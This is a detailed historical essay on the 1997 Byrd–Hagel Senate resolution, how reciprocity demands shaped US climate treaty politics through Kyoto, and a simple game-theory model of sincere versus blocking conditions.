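# The Byrd–Hagel Resolution and Reciprocity Demands as a Way to Avoid Commitment

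## Treaties, conditional promises and the climate talks before July 1997

The United States Senate adopted the Byrd–Hagel Resolution, a statement of opinion, by 95 votes to 0 in July 1997. Its sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The Senate declared that the United States should not sign any climate agreement that put new limits on rich countries unless developing countries took on commitments in the same period. Five months later, governments concluded the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty with binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions. The Clinton administration signed it anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and the United States never became a party.

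The resolution is a well-known case of a country making its own restraint depend on restraint by others. Governments have made similar demands in later climate pledges and in arms control, and the demand came up again in 2025 and 2026 in the dispute over slowing AI development. Some of these demands were serious offers and others were ways to avoid ever acting, but both kinds can be worded the same way.

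### How the United States joins a treaty

The US Constitution lets the president make treaties with the "advice and consent" of the Senate. Many scholars think the framers meant the president to consult senators during negotiations and then ask for their approval at the end. George Washington went to the Senate in August 1789 to discuss treaties with the Southern Indians and, by observers' accounts, found it so frustrating that he vowed never to return in person for that purpose. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, describes how early presidents soon stopped seeking the Senate's advice during negotiations, and how the Supreme Court came to treat negotiation as the president's power alone.

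The executive branch negotiates a treaty, and a US official signs the finished text. Most modern treaties bind the country only after ratification, a later formal act in which the government deposits a document with, for example, the United Nations.

Once the president submits a treaty to the Senate, it goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can report it to the full chamber or do nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that a treaty the committee has not acted on stays with the committee when a Congress ends, whereas a pending bill dies. If a treaty reaches the floor, senators vote on a "resolution of ratification", which needs the support of two-thirds of those present and voting. If all 100 senators vote, approval takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. A simple majority can attach conditions, which the president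 must accept in order to ratify the treaty.

Only the president can ratify a treaty, though people often say the Senate does. Arthur Rynearson, who used to draft treaty conditions for senators, explains in the U.S. Senate's *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process* that the Senate's consent is necessary but not sufficient, since a president who has it may still decide not to ratify. A president can also avoid the two-thirds Senate vote by using an executive agreement, which still binds the country internationally, or a non-binding instrument. Senators have ways of objecting, and Rynearson remembers a committee chairman who threatened to stall diplomatic appointments unless the president submitted a particular agreement as a treaty.

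A sense-of-the-Senate resolution has no formal place in the treaty process. One chamber adopts it, the president does not sign it, and it has no force of law, as the Congressional Research Service's *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* (2016) sets out. Senators cannot use one to forbid an administration to negotiate or sign, and they do not bind themselves to vote the same way later. But they can signal how a vote would probably go, so foreign governments follow these resolutions closely. The margin matters a good deal because a foreign negotiator can infer far more about the chances of reaching two-thirds from a 95–0 vote than from a 51–49 vote. The resolution is also advice in something like the old sense, since senators give it before there is a text to consent to.

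Such a resolution describes what political scientists call a country's win-set, which is all the international agreements that its legislature would approve. Hovi, Sprinz and Bang (2010), in *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol*, take the idea from Robert Putnam's theory of two-level games, in which a negotiator has to satisfy foreign governments and domestic legislators at once. The two-thirds rule makes the American win-set smaller than a simple majority would. A smaller win-set can help negotiators, who may get better terms by pointing to a stubborn legislature (the "Schelling conjecture", after the economist Thomas Schelling). But it also gives them a reason to exaggerate how stubborn the legislature is, and their counterparts may then mistake a real constraint for a bluff.

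### The 1992 convention and the Berlin Mandate

The Kyoto talks grew out of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments finished in May 1992 and opened for signature at the Rio Earth Summit the following month. The convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. Every party has some duties, such as counting its emissions and drawing up a programme of measures to limit them, but the convention otherwise treats countries differently (United Nations, 1992). Article 3 sets out the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", meaning that all countries share the problem but owe different amounts of effort. Under the same article, developed countries "should take the lead".

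Annex I to the convention lists the countries that were supposed to lead. *Global Climate Change* (Morrissey, 1996), a briefing for Congress, reprints the early version, which has 36 entries: 24 Western and other industrialized countries, 11 formerly communist ones and the European Economic Community. China, India, South Korea and Singapore were not on it, although Singapore was by then much richer than Romania or Ukraine, which were. The convention provided for a review of the list by the end of 1998, but a change needed the approval of the country concerned.

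Under the convention, Annex I countries were to adopt policies "with the aim of returning" their emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the decade. The politics in Washington depended on this aim not being an obligation. Sue Biniaz, for nearly three decades the State Department's lead climate lawyer, told the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program in January 2026 that the Senate approved the convention by voice vote, basically unanimously. Republicans wanted confirmation that the aim was not legally binding. They also wanted some assurance, which in Biniaz's account was never ironclad, that any later agreement with binding targets would come back to the Senate. Those who were unhappy were mostly Democrats, who would have preferred a binding target. The text already divided rich and poor countries, but this was easier to accept while no country's emissions target was binding.

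The convention also contains a conditional promise by developing countries. Under Article 4.7, how far they carry out their commitments "will depend on" whether developed countries deliver the money and technology they have promised. Poorer countries had written this condition into the treaty five years before the Senate adopted its own.

At their first conference, the parties had to review whether the 1990 aim was adequate. They met in Berlin from 28 March to 7 April 1995, with Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, presiding, and concluded that it was not. They agreed to negotiate a protocol or other legal instrument for the period after 2000, with numerical limits for Annex I countries by dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020. For all other countries, the process would "not introduce any new commitments", though their existing duties would continue. The United States proposed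 the decision's name, the Berlin Mandate, according to the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on Its First Session* (1995).

Governments gave their reasons in the decision. Developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions. Emissions per person in developing countries were still relatively low, and those countries' share of emissions would have to grow as they met their social and development needs. James Gustave Speth, the head of the UN Development Programme, gave the conference another reason. He said poorer countries were likely to suffer most and had less capacity to adapt, so Annex I countries had an obligation "to act first and to act most".

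These were strong arguments about fairness in 1995, but critics could also use the point about growth. If developing countries' share of emissions was bound to rise, limits on Annex I countries alone would cover a shrinking share of the total. Morrissey records the complaint that developing countries had no way to move up into Annex I as their economies grew. Timothy Wirth, the State Department's under secretary for global affairs, favoured what he called a "graduation to compliance". Defenders could reply that the mandate covered only the next agreement, and State Department officials argued that different duties were a way to get developing countries to report their emissions at all.

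Reactions in Berlin differed widely. India had submitted a draft on behalf of many developing countries that became the basis for discussion, and its delegate was satisfied. Several small island states, which had proposed that Annex I countries cut emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2005, were disappointed that the mandate set no specific targets. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela entered formal reservations. Biniaz recalls that the United States was not very happy that only Annex I countries faced any constraint on their emissions. Hovi and colleagues write that the administration accepted the mandate against the advice of several lawmakers and angered senators by doing so.

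By July 1996, fifteen months after Berlin and a year before the Senate voted, the administration was making two demands that were hard to combine. At a conference in Geneva it called for legally binding targets. Morrissey reports that its officials also emphasised that any medium- or long-term goals the United States was likely to support would require all developed and developing countries to participate.

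### Leakage and the reciprocity condition

Members of Congress who disliked the mandate talked mainly about whether different commitments would put the United States at a disadvantage in world markets. Part of this worry is about leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places without the restriction. Suppose emission limits make steel more expensive to produce at home, so domestic mills cut their output and emit 100 tonnes less. Foreign mills take over some of the orders and emit 40 tonnes more. Leakage is then 40%, so the world's emissions have fallen by only 60 tonnes, and the country with the limit has lost part of an industry. If the foreign mills are dirty enough, leakage can exceed 100%, and the limit then raises the world's emissions.

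Leakage is a good reason to want other countries to join, but a weaker reason to do nothing until they have. The case for waiting depends largely on how much leakage there is, and there are other ways to address it. The European Union's carbon border mechanism, for instance, puts a charge on imports from countries that do not price their emissions.

Politicians nonetheless often propose waiting for others as the remedy. They do this through a reciprocity condition, which is a promise to accept a limit only if named others accept one too. If the condition prevents commitment because it is unlikely to be met, it is a blocking condition, whether or not the politicians who set it intend that. An example with invented numbers shows why their intention is so hard to infer from the promise.

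Two kinds of actor would rather see nobody act than act alone, and both would enjoy a free ride if the other side acted without them. They differ only in how they value mutual restraint.

| Outcome | Value to the willing actor | Value to the unwilling actor |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides act | 4 | 1 |
| Only the other side acts | 3 | 3 |
| Neither side acts | 2 | 2 |
| It acts alone | 0 | 0 |

The willing actor has an honest reason to set a condition. Acting alone would leave it with 0, so it needs to know that the other side will act too. If the other side does, the willing actor prefers acting (4) to free-riding (3). The unwilling actor does not want the deal at all, because it prefers carrying on as before to mutual restraint.

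Suppose that without an offer neither side acts, and each kind of actor gets 2. Either kind can announce, "We will act if you act." The other side accepts with probability *p*, and the actor must then honour the offer. Looking willing earns the actor *r* in goodwill from voters or allies, whether or not the other side accepts.

The willing actor can expect 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) + *r*, or 2 + 2*p* + *r*. That is more than 2 whenever there is any chance of acceptance or any goodwill to earn, so it gains by offering in either case. The unwilling actor can expect 1*p* + 2(1 − *p*) + *r*, or 2 − *p* + *r*, so it gains by offering whenever *r* is greater than *p*.

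If *r* is 0.3 and the chance of acceptance is one in ten, the offer is worth 2.5 to the willing actor and 2.2 to the unwilling one, and both will make it. If the chance rises to one in two, the offer is worth 3.3 to the willing actor and 1.8 to the unwilling one, so the unwilling actor does not make it. An unwilling actor therefore risks little by making an offer when refusal is likely, which is also when an audience can learn least from hearing one. The exact threshold depends on the numbers. If mutual restraint left the unwilling actor worse off than inaction by 5 instead of 1, *r* would have to exceed 5*p*, and only an offer almost certain to fail would be worth making.

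The two actors want different things from the other side. A higher *p* is good for the willing actor and bad for the unwilling one, so practical tests of a condition have to start from that difference.

These results assume that an accepted offer is binding. If the unwilling actor can break its promise without penalty, it waits for the other side to act and then does nothing, which gives it 3 instead of 1. Its expected result becomes 2 + *p* + *r*. It now gains from making the offer at any *p*, and it wants the other side to accept. Only a penalty larger than 2, the gain from breaking the promise, would make it keep its word.

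The willing actor still doesn't want to cheat, but the possibility of cheating hurts it. Suppose the side receiving the offer is willing too. It gets 2 if it refuses. If it accepts and acts, it gets 4 when the offer is sincere and 0 when it isn't, so it should accept only if it thinks the offer is more likely to be sincere than not. Otherwise, it will refuse honest offers along with dishonest ones. If the receiving side can also break its word, a willing actor that makes an offer risks acting alone and getting 0, and may do better to say nothing.

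Real treaties fall between these two cases. The 1992 convention lets a party withdraw on one year's notice after its first three years, and Biniaz shares the mainstream legal view that a US president can use that clause without asking the Senate. In January 2026 the White House announced that the United States would withdraw.

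## What the Senate resolution demanded and why 95 senators could vote for it

Senate Resolution 98 was a sense-of-the-Senate resolution, so it committed its supporters to little. They set conditions for the United States to sign a climate treaty but didn't promise to approve a treaty that met them. This made the resolution easy to support, as did its wording, which senators with opposite views on climate change could interpret in their own way.

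The Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 98* (1997) lists 46 sponsors on 12 June 1997, the day Byrd introduced the resolution. A subcommittee that Hagel chaired held hearings on 19 and 26 June, and the Committee on Foreign Relations approved the text by voice vote on 17 July. The resolution had 65 sponsors when the full Senate took it up on 25 July, days before the next round of climate talks in Bonn.

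### The text, clause by clause

The final version, the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), has a long preamble followed by two conditions on signing a climate agreement, one about developing countries and the other about harm to the American economy.

Under the developing-country clause, the United States should not sign an agreement with new emission limits for Annex I countries unless the agreement also "mandates new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period". A compliance period is the span of years in which countries must keep to their limits under a treaty.

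Several of these words ruled out an easy way to comply. Developing countries' existing duties under the 1992 convention, such as counting their emissions, were not new. A general pledge to do more would not be specific or scheduled, and a voluntary programme would not be mandated by the agreement.

Other parts of the resolution were vague. The commitments had to "limit or reduce" emissions, which would let a country's emissions grow as long as they grew less than they otherwise would have. The drafters gave no figure for the limits and did not specify whether developing countries had to start when rich countries did or only at some point before the period ended. The 129 developing countries counted in the preamble ranged from China to the very poorest, and it is unclear whether all of them had to accept a limit.

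Even on the loosest reading, senators were asking for new commitments from developing countries, which governments had ruled out in the Berlin Mandate two years earlier. No agreement with binding limits for rich countries could satisfy both the mandate and the Senate. To meet the Senate's condition, American negotiators would have had to persuade other governments, including those that benefited from the exemption, to reopen the mandate with five months to go.

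The resolution's preamble cites the exemption for developing countries and calls it "environmentally flawed". It also notes the State Department's compromise, which was to take up limits for those countries only after governments had adopted an agreement in Kyoto.

The resolution added, after an "or", that the United States should stay out of any agreement that "would result in serious harm to the economy of the United States". Either objection was grounds for rejecting a treaty, so one that bound China and India as tightly as the United States could still be rejected for the harm it would do to the US economy.

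The resolution does not define serious harm or specify who would judge it. Estimates of job losses varied widely. A newspaper article that Hagel put into the record gave a figure of 250,000, Hagel quoted a union estimate of 1.25 to 1.5 million, and Wendell Ford of Kentucky spoke of 600,000 a year. Hagel also told the Senate that the administration had given up on its own economic model a week earlier. He considered this a scandal, but still concluded that the treaty had no hope of passing the economic test.

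Other countries could not satisfy this clause by acting, so it is not a reciprocity condition. A government that wants a treaty could still use it in good faith to limit the economic cost, which wider participation would lower by reducing leakage. But the clause also protected anyone who didn't want a treaty at all. In the previous section's model, an unwilling actor risks having its offer accepted. An unwilling senator faced less of that risk, because even if China agreed to binding limits, the senator could still vote no because of the cost.

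Senators also wanted any treaty submitted for their advice and consent to come with an explanation of the laws and regulations it would require and an analysis of its costs to the economy. The president was supposed to judge economic harm before signing, but the analysis was due only when the treaty reached the Senate, after signing.

Byrd and Hagel's first version did not include the plan for a Senate observer group. They added it late, in the preamble, as a wish rather than a condition. The Senate's majority and minority leaders would appoint a bipartisan group to monitor the talks and report back. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Conditions Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) calls this degree of oversight unusual. Byrd told Hagel's subcommittee that senators wanted the administration to know they would be "looking over their shoulder".

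Both conditions applied to signing, a step on which senators have no vote. Byrd explained that the Senate wanted to be "in on the takeoff, not just on the landing". The conditions also had no end date. Biniaz points out in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* (2018) that they covered any later climate agreement as well as the one in Kyoto.

### What senators thought they were voting for

The Senate allotted two hours for debate on the resolution, split equally between the two sides, although nobody opposed it. Pat Roberts of Kansas got two minutes and complained that colleagues wanted to "leap on their airplanes at 12 o'clock". Many senators submitted written statements instead of speaking.

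The Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) has speeches or statements from 24 senators, all of whom voted for the resolution. Nine treated climate change as a real threat, ten questioned the science, and five talked mostly about jobs and foreign competition.

Byrd was among the nine. He was 79, represented a coal state and told the subcommittee that he needed no scientific analysis to see that the weather had changed since he was a boy. On the floor he said there was enough evidence to justify "taking some action and taking it now". He wanted developing countries to make binding commitments in Kyoto and start meeting them at once. He said the first steps could be "relatively modest" and grow over five, seven or ten years, and each country's limits should fit its level of development. He did not want to choke off growth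 in Mexico or China.

Two colleagues asked Byrd to confirm on the record what the resolution required of developing countries. Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico had not sponsored it because he feared it would hold the poorest countries to the same obligations as the United States. He pointed out that South Korea and Gambia were both outside Annex I. Byrd replied that the clause did not call for identical commitments, and he gave John Chafee of Rhode Island the same answer.

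But Byrd had also made arguments that senators who did want equal treatment could use. When he introduced the resolution, he argued that what was good for the developed goose should be good for the developing gander. In his prepared testimony, which the Congressional Record (1997) reprinted on 23 June, he objected to a treaty that did not "equally commit" countries like China. In the next paragraph, though, he asked for commitments suited to each country's industrialization.

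John Kerry of Massachusetts, who managed the time for the other side, thought a developing country could take "2 years, 3 years, 5, or longer" to reach a goal and still be acting within the same compliance period, provided it was making an honest effort and had agreed to a binding commitment by a definite date. Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut went further, saying rich countries could start cutting first as long as developing countries committed to begin before the period ended. This is hard to reconcile with Byrd's insistence that everyone start together.

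Trent Lott, the majority leader, thought developing countries would have to comply with "the same regulations at the same time in the same treaty". Mitch McConnell of Kentucky wanted every nation to agree to the same emission levels and timetables. Both men sponsored the resolution, but Byrd, its author, told Bingaman and Chafee he had not written such a condition.

Jon Kyl of Arizona, who was not a sponsor, gave the clearest account of the problem. He said some thought the clause required identical limits and dates, while others thought it required only a common timetable. He considered a common timetable worthless, because negotiators could set very strict limits for rich countries and very lax ones for everyone else while keeping them all on the same schedule.

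Hagel and Byrd agreed on the text of the resolution but on little else. Hagel said scientists had "not even come close" to concluding that there was a problem, and he worried that an international body might inspect American companies and shut them down. He also opposed emissions trading, in which a country that exceeds its limit buys allowances from one that emits less than its limit. The resolution does not mention trading, but trading was relevant to both of its conditions. Kerry argued that it would cut costs for American industry and give developing countries a reason to accept limits, because they would have something to sell. Byrd thought negotiators should explore it. Max Baucus of Montana said that trading in sulphur dioxide, the pollutant behind acid rain, had reduced American emissions at less than a tenth of the cost industry had predicted. If they were right, Hagel opposed one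 of the better ways to meet his own resolution's conditions.

Larry Craig of Idaho, another sponsor, told the Senate that under the resolution the country should not become involved "unless the science is sure", a condition that isn't in the text.

Kerry said openly that some of the sponsors were not negotiating in good faith. He described the group as a "strange hybrid" of senators, including some who "do not want any treaty" and some whose aim was "to really have nothing happen". Byrd answered, "That may be so. This Senator is not one of those."

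Kerry was talking about his colleagues' motives, which are hard to prove, but at least one senator stated his openly. James Inhofe of Oklahoma, a sponsor, announced that "regardless of what happens" he would oppose ratification, because he did not accept the science and did not trust the administration's figures on costs. Kyl presumed that many supporters shared his view that the United States should accept binding limits "under no circumstances". Nothing China did, including meeting the reciprocity condition, could have won the votes of senators like these.

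Byrd's position was different, but he also meant his condition seriously. He said he would join in stabbing the treaty in the heart if it came back with developing countries "off the hook". In the last minutes of the debate, Kerry said that nothing in the resolution was inconsistent with the Berlin Mandate. He corrected himself after Byrd replied that the inconsistency was intentional and that a promise by developing countries merely to negotiate later was "simply unacceptable".

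### How one condition united them

The table below shows whether four possible treaties would have met the developing-country clause as Kerry, Byrd and Lott each understood it. The answers follow from their speeches.

| What developing countries agree to | Kerry | Byrd | Lott |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate limits after Kyoto | No | No | No |
| Binding limits that start some years later than those of rich countries | Yes | No | No |
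| Looser binding limits that start at the same time | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same limits at the same time | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three senators rejected the treaty in the top row, which was the one the State Department was proposing. They disagreed about treaties that nobody had proposed, so they could leave those disagreements for later. If the resolution had required identical limits, Kerry, Chafee and Bingaman would have had good reason to vote against it. It would also have lost the support of Byrd, who came up with the resolution, if it had allowed developing countries to start late.

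A few of the resolution's supporters thought the gap between the Senate and the administration was small. Lieberman believed negotiators could carry out the Berlin Mandate in a way that met the resolution, and Bingaman praised the administration's proposal as the most sophisticated in the talks. Baucus reported that Wirth, the administration's chief negotiator, had called Byrd's text "largely on the button". Senators could therefore vote for the resolution while broadly supporting the administration, as several did.

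Senators who wanted a treaty also had reasons to vote yes. Patty Murray of Washington said that the resolution strengthened the American bargaining position, and Frank Murkowski of Alaska expected negotiators to show it to other governments as proof of what the Senate would accept. This is the Schelling conjecture again, in which a legislature that is hard to satisfy helps its own negotiators. A no vote would have looked like a vote to let China pollute freely while American factories closed, and it would have achieved nothing, since the resolution had no legal force. Kerry had an amendment ready but didn't call it up, and settled for getting Byrd's interpretation into the record.

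Senators who wanted no climate treaty liked the resolution's condition because other countries seemed likely to refuse it. Byrd told the Senate that China had shown a "steadfast refusal" to accept binding obligations. These senators could support the resolution at very little risk, and it let them argue about fairness, where they had broad support, instead of about whether the planet was warming.

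The record doesn't show that anyone planned the ambiguity. When Byrd introduced the resolution, he offered to discuss changes to its "verbiage", and on the floor he acknowledged that sponsors might have different views about the treaty. He urged them to read the resolving clause, because "that is where we come together". The sponsors did agree on the clause's wording, but not on what it required.

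These different readings made the negotiators' job harder. If China had offered to slow the growth of its emissions, with a binding limit from the first day, that would have satisfied Byrd's reading of the resolution but not Lott's. A Chinese official studying the debate could not have worked out which offer, if any, would win over two-thirds of the Senate, and so had little reason to make an expensive one. On 22 October President Clinton announced a negotiating position that called for "meaningful participation" by developing countries, and some senators said it complied with the resolution. In the Congressional Record (1997) for the next day, Hagel told them to go back and read the resolution's five pages. He also complained that the administration did not intend to hold developing countries to "the same obligations as the United States", which was closer to Lott's reading than to Byrd's.

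### The vote arithmetic

Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205* records a vote of 95 to 0. The five absent senators were Richard Bryan and Harry Reid of Nevada, Dianne Feinstein of California, Rod Grams of Minnesota and Tom Harkin of Iowa.

If the president had submitted a treaty that failed the developing-country test, approval would have taken 67 votes with all 100 senators voting. Even if the five senators who missed the vote on the resolution had all supported the treaty, it would still have needed 62 of the 95 who voted for the resolution, or nearly two-thirds of the senators who had endorsed that test.

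Even that assumption overstates the treaty's likely support, because Bryan, Reid and Grams all sponsored the resolution. Only Feinstein and Harkin had neither sponsored it nor voted for it. If those two had supported the treaty, it would have needed votes from 65 of the other 98 senators.

The resolution's 65 sponsors were enough to block the treaty on their own. Even if the other 35 senators had all voted for it, the treaty would still have needed the votes of 32 sponsors, about half, to reach the required 67.

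Opponents needed far fewer than 95 votes to stop a treaty, because 34 senators can block one. Even if 61 of the 95 had changed their minds and joined all five absentees, the treaty would have had 66 votes, one short of the number required. A vote of 60 to 40 for the resolution would also have been a serious warning, if the 60 meant it. Because no senator voted against the resolution, supporters of a treaty like the one under negotiation would have had to build their majority almost entirely from senators who had endorsed the resolution's condition.

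These sums assume that senators would have stuck to what they voted for, but they were free not to. Kerry and Lieberman had left themselves room to accept a good deal, and the 71 senators who voted without speaking or submitting a statement had not committed themselves to any reading of the resolution. Of the 24 who took part in the debate, 15 either doubted the science or focused on jobs and competition. That is fewer than half of the 34 needed to block a treaty, so the transcript alone does not prove that enough senators would have held firm.

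The vote is much weaker evidence of what the Senate would have done if developing countries had accepted limits. No senator had promised to approve such a treaty, and Inhofe had promised not to. If 34 senators privately agreed with Inhofe, no treaty with binding limits could have passed, whatever China did. If only 20 did, a treaty on Byrd's terms had a chance, though it would still have had to satisfy the economic-harm clause and Lott's stricter reading. Foreign governments could not tell from the vote how many senators agreed with Inhofe, because the result would have been 95 to 0 in either case.

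## From Kyoto to the US refusal, and how far the resolution caused it

The Senate's resolution could keep the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol only through what two presidents and their advisers chose to do about it. Senators had asked the administration not to sign an agreement like this one, and it signed anyway. They never voted on the treaty itself, because no president submitted it to them. The usual account is still that the resolution kept the United States out. The Clinton Library's *Kyoto Protocol*, for instance, describes the 95–0 vote and says that "as a result" the Senate did not ratify the treaty.

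### The plan before Kyoto

In July 1997, officials drafting a paper for a cabinet-level meeting complained that the developing-country issue looked like "a red herring" that industry lobbies had created to derail the talks. The National Security Archive (2015) obtained the paper under the Freedom of Information Act. The officials still took the Senate seriously. In its draft protocol, the administration was already asking for more than the Berlin Mandate allowed, including a halfway category of commitments for the more advanced developing countries and new talks to give every country a binding target by 2005. Most other governments had rejected both ideas.

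In early September, White House officials concluded, largely because of the resolution, that even these proposals would not satisfy the Senate. They also thought it was too late to get anything stronger into the Kyoto text. *Kyoto Redux* (Wampler, 2009) describes their two-step plan. American negotiators would spell out what they wanted from developing countries, expecting a refusal, and would then "gracefully" offer the same ideas as the agenda for another round of talks after Kyoto. The administration would make US ratification depend on the success of that second round. Another September paper in the Archive's collection, written three months before the treaty was adopted, adds that the White House would not send the first agreement to the Senate until the second round had ended.

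On 22 October, Clinton said publicly that the United States would not assume binding obligations "unless key developing nations meaningfully participate in this effort" (White House, *Remarks by the President on Global Climate Change*, 1997). This reciprocity condition was looser than the Senate's. "Key" limited it to a handful of countries rather than 129, and "meaningfully participate" could cover much less than specific, scheduled commitments. The condition also applied to taking on obligations, which happens at ratification, so Clinton could sign a treaty before the condition was met. Because the wording was vague, he could decide later whether other countries had done enough, but those countries did not know what would be enough.

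Clinton's offer also had a small unconditional part. He said the country could not wait for a treaty before acting, and proposed up to $5 billion in tax cuts and research spending over five years, which Congress would have had to fund. The binding part of his offer was to return emissions to 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012.

Clinton's economic advisers had wanted a weaker target. Wampler's documents show Lawrence Summers, the deputy treasury secretary, suggesting that no target at all might be best. Janet Yellen, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, called even a return to 1990 emission levels by 2040 "aggressive". Treasury officials argued that reaching 1990 levels by 2010 instead of 2040 would cost at least three times as much and make essentially no difference to the climate. They objected to the cost, and would have raised much the same objection if the Senate had never voted.

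### The bargain of December 1997

The Kyoto conference ran from 1 to 11 December. American negotiators held out for Clinton's target, while the European Union wanted cuts of 15% below 1990 levels. Vice President Al Gore then flew in and told the delegation to be more flexible. The United States ended up accepting a 7% cut, according to Bang, Hovi and Sprinz in *US presidents and the failure to ratify multilateral environmental agreements*. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, credited Gore's visit with moving the talks along, but a German whom Hovi and colleagues interviewed said European delegations took the visit to mean that they could get a deal on their own terms.

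The final limits varied. The European Union accepted an 8% cut and Japan 6%. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at 1990 levels, which was easy because their industries had collapsed, and Australia could increase its emissions by 8%. The administration calculated that the American figure was really about 3%, after allowing for forests and a later base year for three of the six gases. But American emissions were rising, so meeting the target would have required emissions in 2008–2012 to be over 30% lower than on existing trends.

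That last estimate comes from Byrd's review of the treaty for the Senate on 29 January 1998, in which he listed what American negotiators had won (Congressional Record, 1998). Rich countries could trade emission allowances and earn credits by paying for cleaner projects in poorer countries under a new Clean Development Mechanism. The treaty also covered all six gases, gave countries a five-year period to meet their limits, and protected some military operations abroad. Europeans had resisted several of these points.

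Developing countries accepted no limits on their emissions. Byrd said China's answer was "an unambiguous 'no'". Stuart Eizenstat, who led the American delegation, called this perhaps "the single disappointment and regret" in remarks printed in The Planning Report (1997). American negotiators had also failed to get a clause that would let a developing country volunteer for a binding target, because some developing countries opposed it. Their opposition made it harder for any other developing country to accept a limit.

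The resolution's two sponsors reacted differently. The day before the talks ended, Hagel, who was in Kyoto, complained that the American position was moving further and further from the resolution, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Kyoto Media Advisory* (1997), a bulletin from a group that opposed the treaty. The National Environmental Trust's *Kyoto Press & Field Briefing #11* (1997), from a group that supported the treaty, reported that Byrd praised the negotiators and would not join in threats to kill it. On 16 December Byrd wrote to Clinton that the agreement was "a worthwhile work in progress" but that Clinton should not sign it yet.

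In his January speech Byrd told the Senate that the protocol met neither of its conditions and had "virtually no chance" of winning a two-thirds vote. His claim about developing countries was well supported. He had less evidence of economic harm, since the administration had not published its analysis, and he conceded that nobody clearly understood the effects. He still wanted the large developing countries to accept binding limits for the same years, 2008–2012. He worried that signing early would weaken the American negotiating position, because developing countries might conclude that the president "has talked tough, but he is signing his name" and hold out for longer.

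### Signed but never submitted

Governments could sign the protocol from March 1998 to March 1999. On 6 February 1998, four senior White House officials advised Clinton in a memo, *Signing Kyoto Protocol* (Stern, McGinty and colleagues 1998), to confirm that he would sign but leave the date open. Byrd and Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader in the Senate, wanted him to wait, while Lieberman, Baucus and Bob Kerrey of Nebraska wanted him to sign soon. The officials warned that if he signed early, Hagel would demand that he submit the treaty at once, and the Senate might hold a "premature" debate. They wanted to keep Byrd friendly because Hagel was unlikely to act without him.

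They said frankly that the key developing countries were very unlikely to agree to participate before the signing period ended, so the president would have to sign without them. Lipscomb quotes them in *Memos regarding "Signing Kyoto Protocol" and "Climate Change COP-6 Negotiations Issues"* as saying that waiting "postpones but probably does not avoid conflict" with Byrd.

The administration tried to recruit developing countries. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright announced a diplomatic "full court press", and American officials promoted voluntary targets in several capitals, including Beijing. Their one clear success came in November 1998 at the next UN climate conference, in Buenos Aires, where President Carlos Menem announced that Argentina would take on a voluntary but binding target. The United States signed the protocol within 24 hours, on 12 November. Kazakhstan also announced a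 voluntary target at the conference.

Argentine officials spent the following year working with American advisers to design a target that limited emissions relative to national income, so that the limit would rise as the economy grew. If the economy grew by 20% and emissions by 10%, for example, emissions per unit of income would fall by about 8%. Poorer countries had objected to the American demand mainly because it would mean giving up growth, and a country could accept this kind of limit without doing so.

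Byrd had told Clinton that he looked forward to receiving commitments from six developing countries: Argentina, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico and South Korea. None of the other five followed Argentina. Its voluntary pledge also did not meet the wording of the resolution, because the Senate wanted commitments that the agreement itself required. The protocol had no clause for voluntary commitments, so Argentina could not have met the condition even for itself without the consent of other governments. *Three Ways to Understand State Actors in International Negotiations* (Downie, 2013), which draws on interviews with American officials about the talks, reports that the Senate remained unconvinced. The pledge still shows that American pressure could move a middle-income country, and that the chance of acceptance was not zero everywhere.

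Some in Congress were meanwhile trying to stop the administration from acting on the treaty at all. In March 1998 Hagel, Lott and Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, asked Clinton to confirm a promise by Eizenstat. The Washington Examiner's *Et Tu, Kyoto* (1998) reported that Eizenstat had told the committee the administration would not impose binding restrictions on companies "through the backdoor" without Senate approval. Republicans later attached a rider to the fiscal 1999 spending bill that, Downie writes, barred funding for Kyoto-related initiatives.

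In July 1998 Hagel went further and proposed a measure that would in effect have stopped the State Department from spending money on "promoting country participation" in the protocol. The Los Angeles Times editorial *The Siege of Kyoto* granted that his complaint about developing countries was reasonable, but observed that he was now working to prevent them from joining. He may have considered the treaty beyond repair, or feared that the administration would present a few thin pledges as "meaningful participation". But a senator who wanted China and India to accept limits would normally have wanted American diplomats to ask them, and Hagel's measure would have made his own condition harder to meet if it had become law.

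By November 2000, before a conference in The Hague, the State Department saw no realistic prospect of a breakthrough on commitments from developing countries, and Clinton's advisers recommended settling the treaty's other rules without one. In a memo that the National Security Archive also obtained, they acknowledged that opponents could then attack the protocol for failing the Byrd–Hagel test, and that a future administration would have to decide whether to seek more from developing countries before going to the Senate. The talks collapsed anyway, in a dispute between the United States and the European Union over emissions trading and similar mechanisms.

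### Bush's rejection and the treaty without the United States

 

George W. Bush had opposed Kyoto during his campaign. On 13 March 2001, as president, he answered a letter from Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig and Roberts asking for his administration's views on climate change and the protocol. In the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (2001), Bush objected that the protocol "exempts 80 percent of the world" and would cause "serious harm to the U.S. economy". These objections matched the resolution's two conditions, the second almost word for word. He added that the 95–0 vote showed "a clear consensus" that the protocol was unfair and ineffective.

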